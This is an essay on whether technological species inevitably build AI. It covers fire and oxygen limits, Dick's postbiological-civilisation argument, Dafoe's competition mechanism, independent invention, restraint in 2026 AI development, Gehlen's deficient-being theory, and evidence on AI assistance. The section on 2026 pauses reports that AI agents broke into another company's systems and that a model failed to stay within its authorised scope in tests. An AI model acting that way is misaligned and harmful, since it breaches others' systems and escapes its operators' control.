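Open fires need more oxygen than animals do. In experiments with paper, combustion stopped when oxygen fell to about 16% of the air, ignition was very unlikely below 18.5%, and it became certain only above 20%. Balbi and Frank put the practical threshold for fire at 18%, compared with 21% in the air today. They estimate that the smallest mammals need about 12%, and according to figures in Mills and colleagues, permanent human settlement needs at least 11% to 12%. An atmosphere with 15% oxygen could therefore support people but not open fires. Balbi and Frank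 think fire may have been impossible on Earth for tens of millions of years around 180 to 200 million years ago. If so, a toolmaking species alive then could not have cast metal.

They consider whether a species could instead concentrate sunlight, use volcanic heat or find a natural nuclear reactor. Fluorine and chlorine also support combustion, but they react too readily to build up in an atmosphere. None of these substitutes is as widespread, portable or easy to control as a wood fire. The oxygen threshold is therefore an obstacle to technology, but it doesn't prove that technology is impossible below it. The argument also assumes that other species would need metal at the same stage of development as we did. The same limit would apply to machines that remained after their makers were gone, if they relied on industry that burns fuel in air.

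Open fires can't burn underwater, however much oxygen the air contains. This may explain dolphins' lack of technology better than any defect in their minds. Dolphins also have only their mouths to hold tools with. The explanation about fire applies to octopuses as well, which have eight capable arms but can't light a furnace underwater. Lineweaver concludes that a large brain may be necessary for building a radio telescope but is certainly not sufficient.

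Hands may matter less to technology than people tend to assume. Crows and cockatoos make good tools with their beaks, and elephants can do many things with their trunks. These animals live on land in air that supports fire, yet they have no metallurgy. Mussini thinks this is because they lack open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps the improvements of the last and adds its own. A bigger brain alone would not produce such a culture. New Caledonian crows may have the beginnings of one, but humans are the only animals whose culture has kept accumulating without apparent limit.

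### What one technological species can show

An observation selection effect removes most of the evidence our own lineage could have given, because we had to be intelligent to ask the question. It affects other lineages much less. We would be here to ask whether or not crows could make tools, so Mussini is right to treat separate origins of intelligence as real evidence that animals tend to evolve it. But we have only one example of intelligence leading to technology, so we have the least evidence about how often that happens, which is the question that matters most to SETI.

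Being the only technological species on Earth is weak evidence about how readily evolution produces such species. The first one on any planet is alone at the start, even if others would have followed. Suppose the chance of finding ourselves alone is 99% if technology is a fluke, and 90% if it is common on planets with animals, because the first technological species appears well before any others or suppresses its rivals. Someone who gave the fluke view a 50% chance should then raise that only to 52%. These percentages are invented, but the shift stays small as long as we would very probably be alone on either view.

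The long time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is better evidence. According to a Centauri Dreams account of work by the astronomer David Kipping, it counts strongly against the idea that intelligence usually evolves quickly. But Kipping finds odds of only 3 to 2 in favour of intelligence being rare, which is too weak to rule out either Lineweaver's view or Mussini's.

Kipping and Lewis have since argued that the least plausible position is the middle one, that about half of living worlds develop technology. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) explains their reasoning with an unknown compound dropped into many vessels of water. One should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, because it would dissolve in half only under contrived conditions. Likewise, they argue, if conditions on living worlds are broadly alike, either nearly all of those worlds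 should develop technology or hardly any should. Earth would look much the same in either case. If they are right, someone who doesn't know whether evolution tends to produce technological species should divide their belief between the two possibilities rather than settle on a rate of one planet in two.

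## Whether societies that can build AI will build it

The building step is the claim that a species with radio and electronic computers will go on to build AI if it lasts long enough. Dick argued for this in detail in 2003, as one answer to the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that if the galaxy holds many civilisations, and some are far older than ours, they have had time to reach us, yet we see no sign of them. Dick thought that a civilisation even a few thousand years ahead of us would probably consist of machines, and that SETI researchers were wrong to expect older and wiser versions of ourselves.

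### Dick's three premises

Dick first estimates how old other civilisations could be. He takes the universe to be 13.7 billion years old and supposes that the earliest Sun-like stars with rocky planets formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence took five billion years to evolve there, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the first intelligent beings appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our own galaxy four to five billion years ago. Carter's argument suggests that intelligence may usually take far longer to evolve. But Dick needs only a maximum age, so it is enough for intelligence to have evolved that quickly on one early planet.

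He then argues that technological civilisations last more than 100 years, and probably much longer. We are the only example, and we have had radio for about a century, so the evidence supports only the 100 years. For the claim that they last much longer, he relies on a survey of disasters. He thinks some part of the world would keep its technology through a nuclear war. An asteroid or comet large enough to destroy civilisation may strike about every 300,000 years, but a species that had settled in space could survive it. He also cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave civilisation a 70% chance of lasting another five centuries and believed that if it did, it could last for millions of years.

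The argument depends almost entirely on the remaining premise, that cultural evolution eventually overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence. Dick supports this premise by proposing the Intelligence Principle. He argues that the central driving force of cultural evolution is the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence, and that people will improve intelligence as far as it can be improved. He expects any society that has the opportunity to improve intelligence to do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril".

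His evidence is that people, groups and nations constantly seek better education and information because knowledge gives them an advantage, and that a bigger brain let *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids. Neither quite supports the principle. By his own account, the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, so people have gained knowledge since then without becoming more intelligent in his sense. They can want more knowledge without wanting to build better minds. The bigger brain came from natural selection rather than from a society's choice to improve intelligence.

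The principle also doesn't specifically predict AI, because biotechnology or genetic engineering would satisfy it equally well. Dick favours AI because he thinks the structure of the human brain limits how far genetic engineering can go. But a society could follow the principle, at least for a while, by making its children somewhat more intelligent without building AI.

### One civilisation in a million

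Dick counts a civilisation's lifetime from its first electronic computers, which on Earth arrived at almost the same time as the ability to communicate by radio across space. He then matches lifetimes to stages.

| Lifetime | Stage | Consequence for SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Civilisations are scarce but near our level, so radio contact is possible |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Hybrid of organism and machine | Searchers need a mixture of methods |
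| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Direct radio contact is unlikely |

The boundaries come from forecasts about Earth, such as those by Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler wrote in 1994 that people should be able to build a machine as intelligent as themselves in "about thirty-odd years". Dick leaves a generous margin and concludes that a civilisation which has had computers for a thousand years has almost certainly become postbiological.

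From this he calculates that only one civilisation in a million is biological, dividing a biological phase of about a thousand years by a billion years, roughly the age he thinks civilisations could reach. This ratio gives the share of civilisations that are biological only if civilisations typically last a billion years. If they all lasted 10,000 years, and new ones appeared at a steady rate, a tenth of them would be in their first thousand years at any moment.

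Exceptions to the Intelligence Principle would change Dick's figure of one in a million far more than early extinctions would. If 99% of civilisations died after 500 years and the other 1% lasted a billion, the survivors would accumulate over such a long time that only about one living civilisation in 20,000 would be biological. But if one long-lived civilisation in a hundred declined to build AI and stayed biological for its whole billion years, about one in a hundred would be biological, which is ten thousand times Dick's figure. His figure therefore assumes that almost no society permanently refuses to build AI.

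He admits that he has little basis for such an assumption. He reviews several attempts to explain culture in Darwinian terms, including memetics, which treats ideas as units that spread and compete as genes do. He finds that social scientists have no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution, and he doubts that even an accepted theory could predict our own future, let alone anyone else's. He therefore relies on extrapolating current trends and on "only the most general evolutionary concepts".

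Dick also considers whether moral objections might stop AI. He remarks that the American controversy over abortion would pale beside one over replacing the human species, and he mentions Francis Fukuyama's case for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. He replies that such objections may lose their force in the long run, "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". This reply is circular because it assumes the principle is true, which anyone who thinks moral objections could stop AI already doubts.

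Writers who adopted the principle have added little support for it. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, assume that something like it typically motivates advanced civilisations, though they call the actual preferences of such civilisations "entirely unknown". Miletić, however, argues that every planet eventually faces a catastrophe, so a species that wants to survive must leave home, and that it will send thinking machines because space kills carbon-based bodies. This argument would apply even to a civilisation with no rivals. But it supports only as much machine intelligence as the journey requires, and a species could try to build sealed habitats for itself instead.

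### Competition as the mechanism

The words "at its own peril" suggest a better defence of the principle than the one Dick develops. If societies that decline AI fall behind those that build it, the principle doesn't have to describe what every society wants. AI would spread even if most societies disliked it, because the builders would outgrow, conquer or frighten the rest. Dick hints at this defence, but the rival he names is AI itself, which might overwhelm a species that failed to improve its own mind. That threat can't explain why anybody built the first AI, because it arises only once AI exists.

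The political scientist Allan Dafoe has worked out the competitive mechanism more carefully, in a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he described the academic dispute that led him to it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul treated technology almost as an agent that carried people along with it. This was a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Their critics, the social constructivists, studied how people had designed particular machines, such as the bicycle, and found competing visions and many dead ends, but nothing that had fixed the design in advance.

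Dafoe thinks the two sides were looking at different scales. He imagines scientists who explain waves by the wind and by thrown stones. A colleague tells them that the water is highest whenever the Moon is overhead, but they dismiss the finding because nobody knows how the Moon could pull on water. In this analogy, long-run trends in technology are like the tide, which was real but needed a mechanism to explain it. The mechanism Dafoe proposes is that groups are free to ignore a new technology until one of them uses it to become richer or stronger. The others must then adopt it or lose resources to that group.

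Much of this happens without a war, because governments imagine how a rivalry would go and act before they lose it. A technology can also spread even if it isn't good for the people who adopt it. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which probably made the median person less healthy.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. After the Tokugawa shoguns came to power in the early seventeenth century, they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says the Japanese eventually forgot how to make them. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns, since villagers kept using them to protect their crops. The policy lasted about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon, and promised to return with more. Within about 15 years a revolution had replaced the regime, and the new government set out to learn all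 of the West's industrial techniques. Dafoe concludes that Japan did have a choice, but only for as long as the Western powers chose not to interfere. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan had that much time only because it is an island.

The example shows that the mechanism depends on several conditions. There must be at least two groups, close enough to threaten each other. The technology must give an advantage large enough to overcome whatever protects the groups that abstain, and those groups must be unable to stop the first adopter. A species living under a single government might meet none of these conditions, because it would face no outside threat like Commodore Perry's, except from another star system. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot and that the world now has more of a common culture, though he thinks appeals to national security still influence governments.

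Japan also adopted ships and guns that other people had already invented. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states in general rely overwhelmingly on technology from abroad, and that their leaders speed up its adoption when they fear attack or coercion. So competition explains well how AI would spread once somebody had it, but explains less fully why anybody would have it in the first place. Rivals will race to be first only if they can see the advantage in advance. Governments and companies plainly see it in AI today, but hardly anyone foresaw what would come of the first commercial steam engines, which pumped water out of mines.

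### Inventions that people made more than once

Nobody can rerun history to see whether AI appears every time. *Progression of the Inevitable* makes the same point about technology in general, saying that a convincing proof of inevitability would require running the sequence again, with disturbances, and getting the same result. The closest evidence we have is inventions by people who had no contact with each other.

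Farming is the best example of an invention made more than once. People took it up separately in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes, all within several thousand years. Writing has at least three separate origins, in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. These repeated origins make it hard to believe that either invention was a fluke. But all the early farmers were human, and they all started after the last ice age, so their success is good evidence about what humans do in a warm, stable climate but much weaker evidence about intelligent species in general.

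For more recent inventions, the classic evidence is Ogburn and Thomas's (1922) list, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) reports that the cases ran from 1420 to 1901 and included the steamboat, with five claimants, and the electric railway, with six. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable, given the railway and the electric motor.

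Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventions were inevitable, but only once the preconditions were in place. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* adds that a good number of investigators must also have turned their attention to the problem, because of a social need or because their science had led them to it. A society could therefore have all the parts needed for AI and never assemble them, if few people in it wanted a thinking machine.

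The list also leaves out ideas that occurred to just one person, so it shows only that multiple discovery is possible, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*. Researchers who measured how often it happens found low rates. In structural biology, where teams normally deposit their protein models in a database before they publish, only 2.9% of proteins had independent models from more than one team. At the US patent office, disputes over who had invented something first affected about 0.02% of successful applications between 1996 and 2012.

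Clancy then considers a scientist who drops an idea. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. Inventors may also come up with the same invention less often than they used to. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* finds that American patents grew steadily less alike between 1836 and 2023, and that the rate of disputes over who was first fell by 98%.

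This weakens the general thesis that inventions are inevitable, but it matters less for AI. Clancy also finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and the value of a machine that could do any intellectual work is obvious. Patents cover particular devices, whereas AI is a goal that people might reach through many different designs. According to *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, inventions that had a single inventor often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment, but several companies are trying to build AI on purpose.

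### Why several laboratories are not several trials

Those companies have produced similar AI systems at nearly the same time, but their successes have common causes. Their researchers read the same papers, move from one company to another and use chips from the same few suppliers, so the systems may not belong on Ogburn and Thomas's list.

Scientists' work can diverge when they stop reading each other's papers. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans barely touched. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet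 researchers had worked extensively on similar problems. If scientists as similar as these drifted apart within a few years of losing contact, much of the agreement among AI laboratories probably comes from the literature they share.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance that the methods everyone uses can produce AI, and that if they can, all five leading companies will succeed. We would then learn no more from five successes than from one. But if the five had worked in isolation, each with its own 50% chance, all of them would have succeeded only one time in 32, so five successes would be a good reason to think that building AI is easier than we had supposed.

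AI is harder to prevent on Earth because several companies are building it, and if one closed, the others would carry on. But we can infer almost nothing from this about whether another species would have any such companies.

### The single industrial revolution

AI needs electronics, and electronics needs industry, which societies have invented independently far less often than farming. People with brains like ours spent most of the last 100,000 years hunting and gathering. An industrial revolution began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and the rest of the world either copied it or was affected by it. China had printing, gunpowder and a large iron industry centuries earlier, and historians still argue about why no industrial revolution followed.

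The Americas are the closest thing to a second run of human history. People there lived apart from the Old World for more than 10,000 years and independently developed farming, cities and writing, but nobody there was smelting iron when Columbus arrived in 1492. Perhaps they would have industrialised eventually. Britain's industry spread over the planet in about two centuries, which left no time for another society to industrialise independently. A first technological species may likewise prevent others from developing. On Dick's timescale, a species could take a million years to industrialise and still be early.

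That reply works only if a society without industry always keeps some chance of acquiring it, which nobody has shown. The history is therefore evidence against the inevitability claim if the claim covers every intelligent species. It is much weaker evidence if the claim covers only species that already have computers, which is where Dick's argument starts.

### Technologies that people left alone

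Societies sometimes choose not to develop a technology that they have the means to develop. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Biologists in the 1970s agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Grace also lists human cloning. No binding worldwide treaty forbids it, yet nobody has produced a verified human clone, even though scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996 and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018.

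These cases refute the idea that people always build whatever they can, but they are weaker evidence about technologies that give rivals an advantage over one another. A government that cloned its best physicist would wait twenty years or more for any benefit, and the clone might not become a physicist. The biologists resumed their experiments within a couple of years, under safety rules, so they only delayed the work. Restraint was less successful where the military stakes were high. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. AI brings benefits quickly and in many fields at once, so in this respect it resembles a weapon more than it resembles cloning.

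Genetic enhancement of human intelligence is the most awkward case for the Intelligence Principle, because Dick names it as a route to greater intelligence, yet no government is known to be pursuing it on any scale. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, a Chinese court sent him to prison. A defender of the principle can fairly reply that so many genes affect intelligence, each so slightly, that nobody yet knows how to raise it much, and that a few American companies already sell embryo screening that includes predicted intelligence. Even so, an overriding drive to improve intelligence should have produced a larger effort.

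### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This clearly illustrates Dafoe's mechanism, since the company explicitly made its caution depend on the position of its rivals.

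Yet companies did pause later in the year. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

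These pauses are weak evidence either way. A system that ignores its limits is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a company might hold it back for purely commercial reasons. The completed pauses lasted weeks. Dafoe's mechanism predicts that pauses by single companies will be short, but they would also be short if the faults took a few weeks to fix. No leading company has tried stopping for years while its rivals carried on. If one had done so and kept its position, that would have been strong evidence against the mechanism.

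In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and for governments to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Their asking for this suggests that they couldn't comfortably slow down alone. A company that can't stop alone may be quite willing to stop if all the others do, so competition can push companies towards an outcome that few of them want.

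A government could remove the problem by holding every company to the same limit. The American government has declined to do so, and President Trump promised never to hold the industry back, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Even a government willing to impose a limit would face a similar problem, because it has foreign rivals.

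Earth now seems to meet the conditions for Dafoe's mechanism. Several groups are competing, all of them can see what they would gain, and none can stop the others. If AI that matches people at all intellectual work is technically possible, someone here will therefore probably build it. But this likelihood depends on how humans have organised themselves into companies and states, and an equally intelligent species could organise itself quite differently.

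### Whether delay counts against inevitability

The inevitability claim has no date attached, so none of these pauses contradicts it, and neither would a pause of a century. This should worry the claim's defenders, because a prediction compatible with every possible delay gives us little idea of what we will see.

Some delays, though, make AI less likely ever to appear. Suppose a society has a 20% chance of building AI in the first decade after it becomes able to, and a ban then halves the chance in each following decade. The chance never reaches zero, but the probability that the society ever builds AI is only about 35%, however long it survives. So even an imperfect ban that keeps getting stronger can prevent AI from being inevitable.

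Building AI may keep getting easier, which would make a ban harder to maintain. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the basic insights behind training neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. He thinks that once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, someone is likely to find the remaining breakthroughs soon. A ban would have to strengthen faster than the technology spreads, so it would probably have to restrict hardware as well as research.

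Dafoe also described the objection that talking about AI as if it were bound to come deprives citizens of the power to imagine something else. If enough people believe that restraint is hopeless, nobody attempts it, and the belief becomes true. He replied that people who want to shape history need a realistic picture of what is possible and should put their effort where it will last. Both points seem right. Competition makes some kinds of restraint futile, such as a permanent halt by one company, but that doesn't mean an agreement among all companies would be futile.

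A delay in building AI could matter more to people on Earth than to SETI researchers. If every civilisation waited 100,000 years before building AI, Dick's one in a million would become one in ten thousand, and SETI researchers would still be looking for machines. For people on Earth, a delay of thirty years could make a large difference even if the inevitability claim is true, because they might spend the time learning how to control AI before they build it.

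## Whether AI makes up for human frailty

People are weak, forgetful and easily misled, so it seems natural that they would build machines to make up for it. This idea combines the claim that human frailty explains why people build thinking machines with the claim that the machines make people less frail. Philosophers have argued about the first claim for more than two thousand years. The second is easier to test, and the results depend a great deal on which frailty the researchers studied.

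### The human as a deficient being

In Plato's *Protagoras*, the titan Epimetheus hands out speed, fur and claws to the animals and has nothing left when he reaches humanity. In the translation excerpted in *Protagoras gives his account of early man to Socrates*, Epimetheus's brother Prometheus finds man "naked and shoeless", without a bed or weapons. Prometheus steals fire and the mechanical arts from the gods to make up for this.

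The German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder put the idea in less mythical terms in 1772. He argued that animals have strong instincts suited to a narrow task, while people have weak instincts and must think instead. He called language "a natural organ of the understanding", which people make for themselves much as bees build cells.

A century later the German geographer Ernst Kapp extended this from language to tools. In *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877), he described tools as "organ projections", in which people unknowingly reproduce their own bodies. The axe reproduces the arm and the lens the eye. He applied the idea to the nervous system too, and Urbanomic's *TH12. Global Vertebral Telegraphy & Neural Neuzeit* quotes him as calling its comparison with the electric telegraph "self-evident". But a projected organ need not be defective. William Stewart makes this point in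 a review quoted in *Organ projection*, where he distinguishes Kapp from later writers who thought of technology as a prosthesis for an inadequate body.

The most important of those later writers was the philosopher and sociologist Arnold Gehlen, who in 1940 called the human being a *Mängelwesen*, or deficient being. He argued that we have no specialised organs or instincts that fit us to a particular environment, so we survive only by intelligently altering whatever environment we find. In *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter*, Gehlen (1957) listed three things that tools do. They replace organs we lack, as weapons replace claws. They strengthen organs we have, as a hammer strengthens the fist and a microscope the eye. And they relieve organs of work, as a cart saves us from dragging a load. An aeroplane does all three, since it replaces the wings we lack, outperforms any natural flier and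 spares us the journey on foot.

Gehlen also saw a long-term trend from replacing organs to replacing living things. Concrete and metal replaced wood, and engines replaced oxen. While people relied on timber and animal muscle, their economies could grow no faster than plants and animals did, and coal and oil removed that limit. He explained the trend with an idea from the philosopher Henri Bergson, that our intellect understands lifeless matter much better than life. This might be a reason to expect a species to build better minds out of silicon before it learns to breed them. Dick's principle needed such a reason and didn't supply one. The reason is weaker now than it was in 1957, because engineers train neural networks on data instead of designing them part by part, and they don't understand the results well.

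### From muscle to mind

Gehlen borrowed three stages from the engineer Hermann Schmidt to extend the account from the body to the mind. In the first, a person using a tool supplies both the strength and the thought. In the second, a powered machine supplies the strength. In the third, an automaton also supplies the thought, so it reaches the goal people set without further physical or mental effort from them.

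The last stage is possible because of feedback, in which a system adjusts what it does according to the results. The thermostat in a water heater, for example, measures the temperature and switches the current on or off. Gehlen noticed that the body regulates blood pressure this way, and that people do almost everything this way too, by acting, seeing what happened and correcting themselves. An automaton copies that loop. He thought a self-steering car was technically conceivable and noted that electronic computers could already solve differential equations better and faster than people. But he warned against concluding that life is mechanical, because two processes can share a form and consist of entirely different things.

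Gehlen quoted with approval a remark by Schmidt that comes close to the inevitability claim. Schmidt wrote that under the same conditions, instinct would again drive any group of people to hand its work over to technology. The remark covers only people, and "the same conditions" may include a great deal, such as the one industrial revolution we know of.

AI fits Gehlen's list well. It can replace a lost voice, strengthen a doctor's eye and relieve an office worker of writing letters. But relieving the mind differs from relieving the body. A person riding in a cart doesn't need strong legs to tell whether it has arrived, but judging a legal opinion drafted by a machine requires legal skill, and maintaining that skill takes practice.

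FreedomLab's *The deficient animal* (2024), an essay co-authored by AI according to its closing note, treats AI as a prosthesis and concludes that we should study how people and machines shape each other instead of fearing that a superintelligence will replace us. That conclusion doesn't follow, because in Schmidt's last stage the prosthesis does the whole job, which leaves it unclear what the person using it contributes.

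### Objections to the deficient being

The philosopher Hans-Eduard Hengstenberg attacked Gehlen's premise in a 1957 text that Kożuchowski (2021) translates into Polish and introduces in *Czy człowiek jest istotą z brakami?*. His main objection is that Gehlen judged people deficient by comparing them with animals. A creature lacks something only if it ought to have it. Nobody calls a chick deficient because it can't think, and a human without hooves or fangs isn't deficient either.

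Hengstenberg thought that humans are specialised for what he called matter-of-factness, the ability to attend to things for their own sake and not just for their usefulness. A hand shaped for swinging through branches would be worse at making tools, so the "unspecialised" hand suits the life humans lead. He also denied that tools substitute for bad organs, because making a tool requires fully developed organs.

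Hengstenberg's objection about the hand seems right, doesn't depend on metaphysics, and damages Gehlen's theory. The rest of his case depends on the belief that a non-biological spirit helps form the human body, which few biologists would accept. His claim that humans are the strongest creatures on Earth, which he supported by citing what people endured in the world wars, is about as one-sided as calling them the weakest.

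Peter Sloterdijk, a more recent German philosopher, asked how evolution could have produced the original deficiency. Natural selection removes animals that can't survive, so a creature unfit for life would have died out before it invented anything. According to *Reflexiones en torno a la idea del hombre como ser carencial* (Alonso Fernández, 2018), Sloterdijk concluded that humans are beings of luxury, who could evolve large brains, bare skin and long childhoods because their groups already protected them. He also suspected that the idea of human deficiency served conservatives who wanted to keep people feeling needy in an age of growing wealth. Alonso Fernández doubts this and thinks Gehlen was mostly responding to the biology of his day.

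Gehlen's partial defence was that "deficient" only compares humans with other animals and doesn't define what humans essentially are. But by that comparison, every animal is deficient. Alonso Fernández points out that tigers lack hands, and tigers haven't invented anything to make up for it.

The idea is best supported for babies. Alonso Fernández cites an estimate that a newborn's brain is only 28% of its adult size, and attributes this to upright walking, which narrowed the birth canal while heads were getting bigger. Other researchers think the energy a mother can supply limits brain growth before birth. On either explanation, human infants are unusually helpless, and adults had to become unusually good at caring for them. This supports an account in which family life and language came first and most technology came much later.

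### Frailty that tools produced

If tools make up for weak bodies, the weak bodies should have come first, but much of the evidence suggests that the tools did. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg, whom Alonso Fernández also discusses, preferred a theory by Paul Alsberg in which our ancestors gradually lost bodily specialisations they no longer needed.

One way to test whether humans are naturally frail is to examine their bones. In *Gracility of the modern Homo sapiens skeleton is the result of decreased biomechanical loading*, Ryan and Shaw (2015) scanned the spongy bone inside the hip joints of 59 people from four archaeological populations and 229 other primates from 31 groups. The mobile foragers had thicker, denser bone than the farmers, and about as much as expected for a wild primate of human size. So light bones are not simply a feature of our species. Bone also responds to exercise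 during a person's life, so some of the difference may not be genetic.

Teeth probably changed through evolution. In *Impact of meat and Lower Palaeolithic food processing techniques on chewing in humans* (2016), Zink and Lieberman had volunteers chew goat meat and root vegetables, either unprocessed or prepared with simple stone-tool methods. They estimated that if early humans got a third of their food from meat, sliced the meat and pounded their roots, they would have needed 17% fewer chews and 26% less force than on a diet of unprocessed roots. Once people prepared food with stone tools, smaller teeth and jaws were little disadvantage.

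Our guts are also small, roughly 60% of the size expected for a primate of our weight, according to Aiello and Wheeler's *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (1995). They suggested that the energy saved went to the brain. A later comparison of 100 mammal species found no trade-off between guts and brains, but a small gut still suits people who eat rich, soft or cooked food. Cooking may have come too late to start the change, since archaeologists disagree about when people began to use fire regularly.

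This evidence suggests a loop in which tools allowed human bodies to become weaker, and the weaker bodies then depended on tools. The loop explains why people can't easily give up technology, but not how they started using it. The evidence also doesn't show that tools caused every human weakness.

### Why a need does not produce its remedy

Even if Gehlen was right that early humans were desperately ill-equipped, it wouldn't follow that they would invent what they needed, since most species that badly needed something they lacked have gone extinct.

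Gehlen himself gave a good example of a need that didn't produce an invention to meet it. The old civilisations of South America had complicated governments and developed religions but no carts or potter's wheels, even though their people had loads to move. He thought the wheel was too abstract an invention to be obvious, because nothing in nature turns on an axle. A lack of suitable draught animals and the steep terrain probably mattered too.

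The need to make up for human frailty also can't explain by itself why AI appeared when it did. People forgot things, made bad decisions and fell ill 50,000 years ago, just as they do now. The explanation has to include things that changed, such as cheap computing and the competition between companies and states.

Gehlen himself did not think that need fully explained technology. He believed that people are fascinated by anything that moves by itself in a regular cycle, from the stars to clocks, because it resembles the rhythms of their own bodies. He cited the inventors who spent centuries on perpetual motion machines, and thought the machine itself captivated them more than any practical use. The French writer Jacques Ellul went further and, according to Anyanwu in *Jacques Ellul and Arnold Gehlen on the Anthropology of the Natural*, thought that technology comes from human freedom and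 not from necessity. If either of them is right, a species could be very frail and have no interest in machines, or be quite robust and build them for fun.

### Frailty of the body

Whether AI helps people is a separate question from why they built it. Its clearest successes so far have been in making up for frailties of the body. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a 45-year-old man whom motor neurone disease had left barely able to speak intelligibly. Researchers implanted 256 electrodes in his brain, and software learned to turn the activity of his neurons into words as he tried to talk. Over about eight months, it got 97.5% of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, at around 32 words a minute. This is what Gehlen meant by replacing an organ. However, the study had only one patient, and his speech through the device was much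 slower than normal conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute.

Breast cancer screening provides much stronger evidence because AI was tested there in a large randomised trial. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

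Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, while those without it found 262, or 5.0 per 1,000. Both groups had about the same rate of false alarms, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, often because the screening missed them. Gommers and colleagues reported the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). That is 12% fewer, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but only suggested that it is better.

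Sensitivity, the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This increase is less decisive than it sounds, because sensitivity would rise even if every additional cancer found were harmless. The saving in radiologists' time is the most secure result, and it may be the most important one in a country short of radiologists. Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

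### Frailty of judgement

The MASAI software helped doctors, whose attention is limited, so it made up for a weakness of judgement as well as of the body. Results across many other tasks are more mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

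A team can be more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone, as when the person is right 70% of the time, the AI 90% and the team 85%. The losses were concentrated in decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, while the few experiments on creating content tended to show gains. Teams also did better when the person was better at the task than the AI, perhaps because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

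The assistance step depends only on the comparison with people working alone, and that comparison favored AI. The comparison with AI working alone matters more for what happens next, because as AI gets better at more tasks, the person will more often be the weaker partner and there will be more reason to leave the person out.

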